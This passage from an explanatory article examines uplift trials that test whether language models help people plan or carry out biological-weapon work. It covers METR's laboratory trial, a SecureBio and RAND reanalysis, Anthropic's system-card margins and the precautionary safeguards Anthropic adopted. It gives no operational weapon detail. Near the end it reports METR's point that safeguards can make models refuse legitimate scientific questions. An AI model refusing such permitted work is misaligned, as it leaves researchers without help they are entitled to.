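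The result applies to novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants may also not have used the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the first core task, so it isn't clear that extra use alone would have helped.

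### The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND

One explanation for the null result was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach. A team from SecureBio and RAND tested this by reading the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the second core task, in which participants had to make a choice at a computer before starting the hands-on work.

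In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. That is a success rate of 21% (12 ÷ 56) for the hands-on part, which suggests a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29).

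Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If correct advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control group. This is a rough upper estimate, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest and might have done better at the hands-on work anyway.

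The reanalysis changes the explanation for the null result, but the group with access to mid-2025 models still had four successes and the control group five. If bad advice caused much of the failure, the result is a poor guide to later models. A lack of practical skill, however, would have held people back whatever model they used.

### Anthropic's margins for Claude Opus 4

AI companies rarely publish trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, credits only Anthropic with one and does not count OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4.

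Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to complete a written planning task about biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
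|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic set two margins based on its threat analysis, which suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more (or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would add significant risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a written task is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence, but kept a similar threshold to be cautious.

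Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower margin of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. This was the right way to use a margin, because an estimate just below 2.8 doesn't show that the true ratio is below 2.8. The 90% interval for Opus 4's ratio includes 2.8 whether the ± figures are standard deviations (about 1.9 to 3.4, if each group had nine people) or 95% margins of error (about 1.6 to 4).

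Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. By the same calculation, the upper end of Sonnet 4's interval is either about 2.3, which comfortably excludes the margin, or just under 2.8, which barely excludes it.

#### Problems with a ratio of scores

With a control score of 25%, a perfect score would be only 4 times as high, so no model could have reached the upper margin of 5 times. The alternative threshold of 0.8 was also unreachable if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, but not if it meant a score of 80%. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking, before a trial starts, that the control group's likely score is low enough for the margin to be reachable.

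A ratio also depends on how many easy marks the rubric includes. Suppose 10 of every 100 marks were so easy that everyone earned them. Without those marks, the averages would be 15 and 53 out of 90, and Opus 4's ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, well above the lower margin, although nobody's plan had changed. The difference would still be 38 marks.

The scores also measure the quality of a plan, not whether it would work. Every participant made at least one critical failure, including those with Opus 4. If a single critical failure would stop a real attempt, the success rate was zero in all three groups, and the ratio of 2.53 only compares the quality of plans that would have failed. The ratio may still be a useful early warning, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer left to correct.

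### From ratios to benchmarks and judgement

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview sets no ratio threshold for its human trials and uses "benchmarks of notable capability" instead. Under a revised safety policy, the company puts less emphasis on evaluations that "rule in" or "rule out" a capability and more on an overall judgement of risk.

In one trial, biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, and the benchmark was an average of fewer than 1.8 failures per plan in the AI group.

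| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

An internet-only control group of six did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11 and a longer deadline, so the comparison between models is approximate.

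The benchmark of 1.8 tests whether people with AI are good at the task. It doesn't involve the control group, so it can't show whether the AI made them good at it and isn't a margin for uplift. Leaving out the control group helps when it has only six people, because a noisy control score can't distort the verdict. But a model could pass because its users were already skilled, or fail even though it greatly improved weak performers. Here the verdict was clear, since even the best plan with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

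Another exercise on the same card had no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a dangerous scenario, and the benchmark was whether any of them produced a plan that graders considered both credible and substantially improved by the model. Nobody did. But zero successes out of ten is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 26%. If one user in 20 could succeed, a group of ten would have no successes about 60% of the time.

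#### The latest exercises

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise on protecting crops in which five biologists worked with experts in using LLMs. All five teams had the model, but only two had a specialist in the subject. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This is some evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge, but five teams are too few to show equivalence, and there was no AI-free group to show how far apart the two kinds of team would have been without the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without it.

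Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 relies on similar statements. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

Such estimates are easy to collect and may be roughly right, but they can't replace a control group. After METR's first trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The graders never saw anyone attempt the work without AI, so a rise from 8.4 to 15 days may reflect better reports, different tasks or different graders.

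Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's second biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. He objects that the numbers keep rising and Anthropic has not made clear what number would cross it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden change in advance. The first objection is hard to answer because, without a margin, a company can describe every result as a modest improvement on the last one, and outsiders can't check whether it would ever have reached a different conclusion.

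Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview acknowledges that the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, which left evidence that was more subjective. That is a good reason for the company to rely less on fixed numbers and combine several kinds of evidence, but it could still state in advance which results would change its mind.

### Acting when an effect cannot be ruled out

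When Anthropic released Opus 4, it added the stricter safeguards without deciding that the model needed them. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop a weapon. It adds that a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper equipment and materials had removed some of the other obstacles. In terms of the tests above, Anthropic required evidence that uplift was below the margin and did not have enough of it.

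Anthropic could also have argued the opposite from an earlier null result. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift. But even the participants without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way, and helped fund the much larger Active Site trial.

That trial's null result does not show that the precaution was a mistake. It rules out a large difference in how many novices complete the core sequence, but not a doubling, and a company that considers a doubling unacceptable would still have reason to keep its safeguards. The result also does not cover later models. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model crosses the first biology threshold, which concerns known weapons, and that it conservatively treats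 its recent models as if they do. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

METR points out that safeguards can also make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions, and that companies need time to reduce such errors. It therefore recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and deciding in advance which results would trigger them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. A company could then release a model before the next trial's results were in, but only if it could tighten the safeguards afterwards, which is not possible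 once people have downloaded the model's weights.
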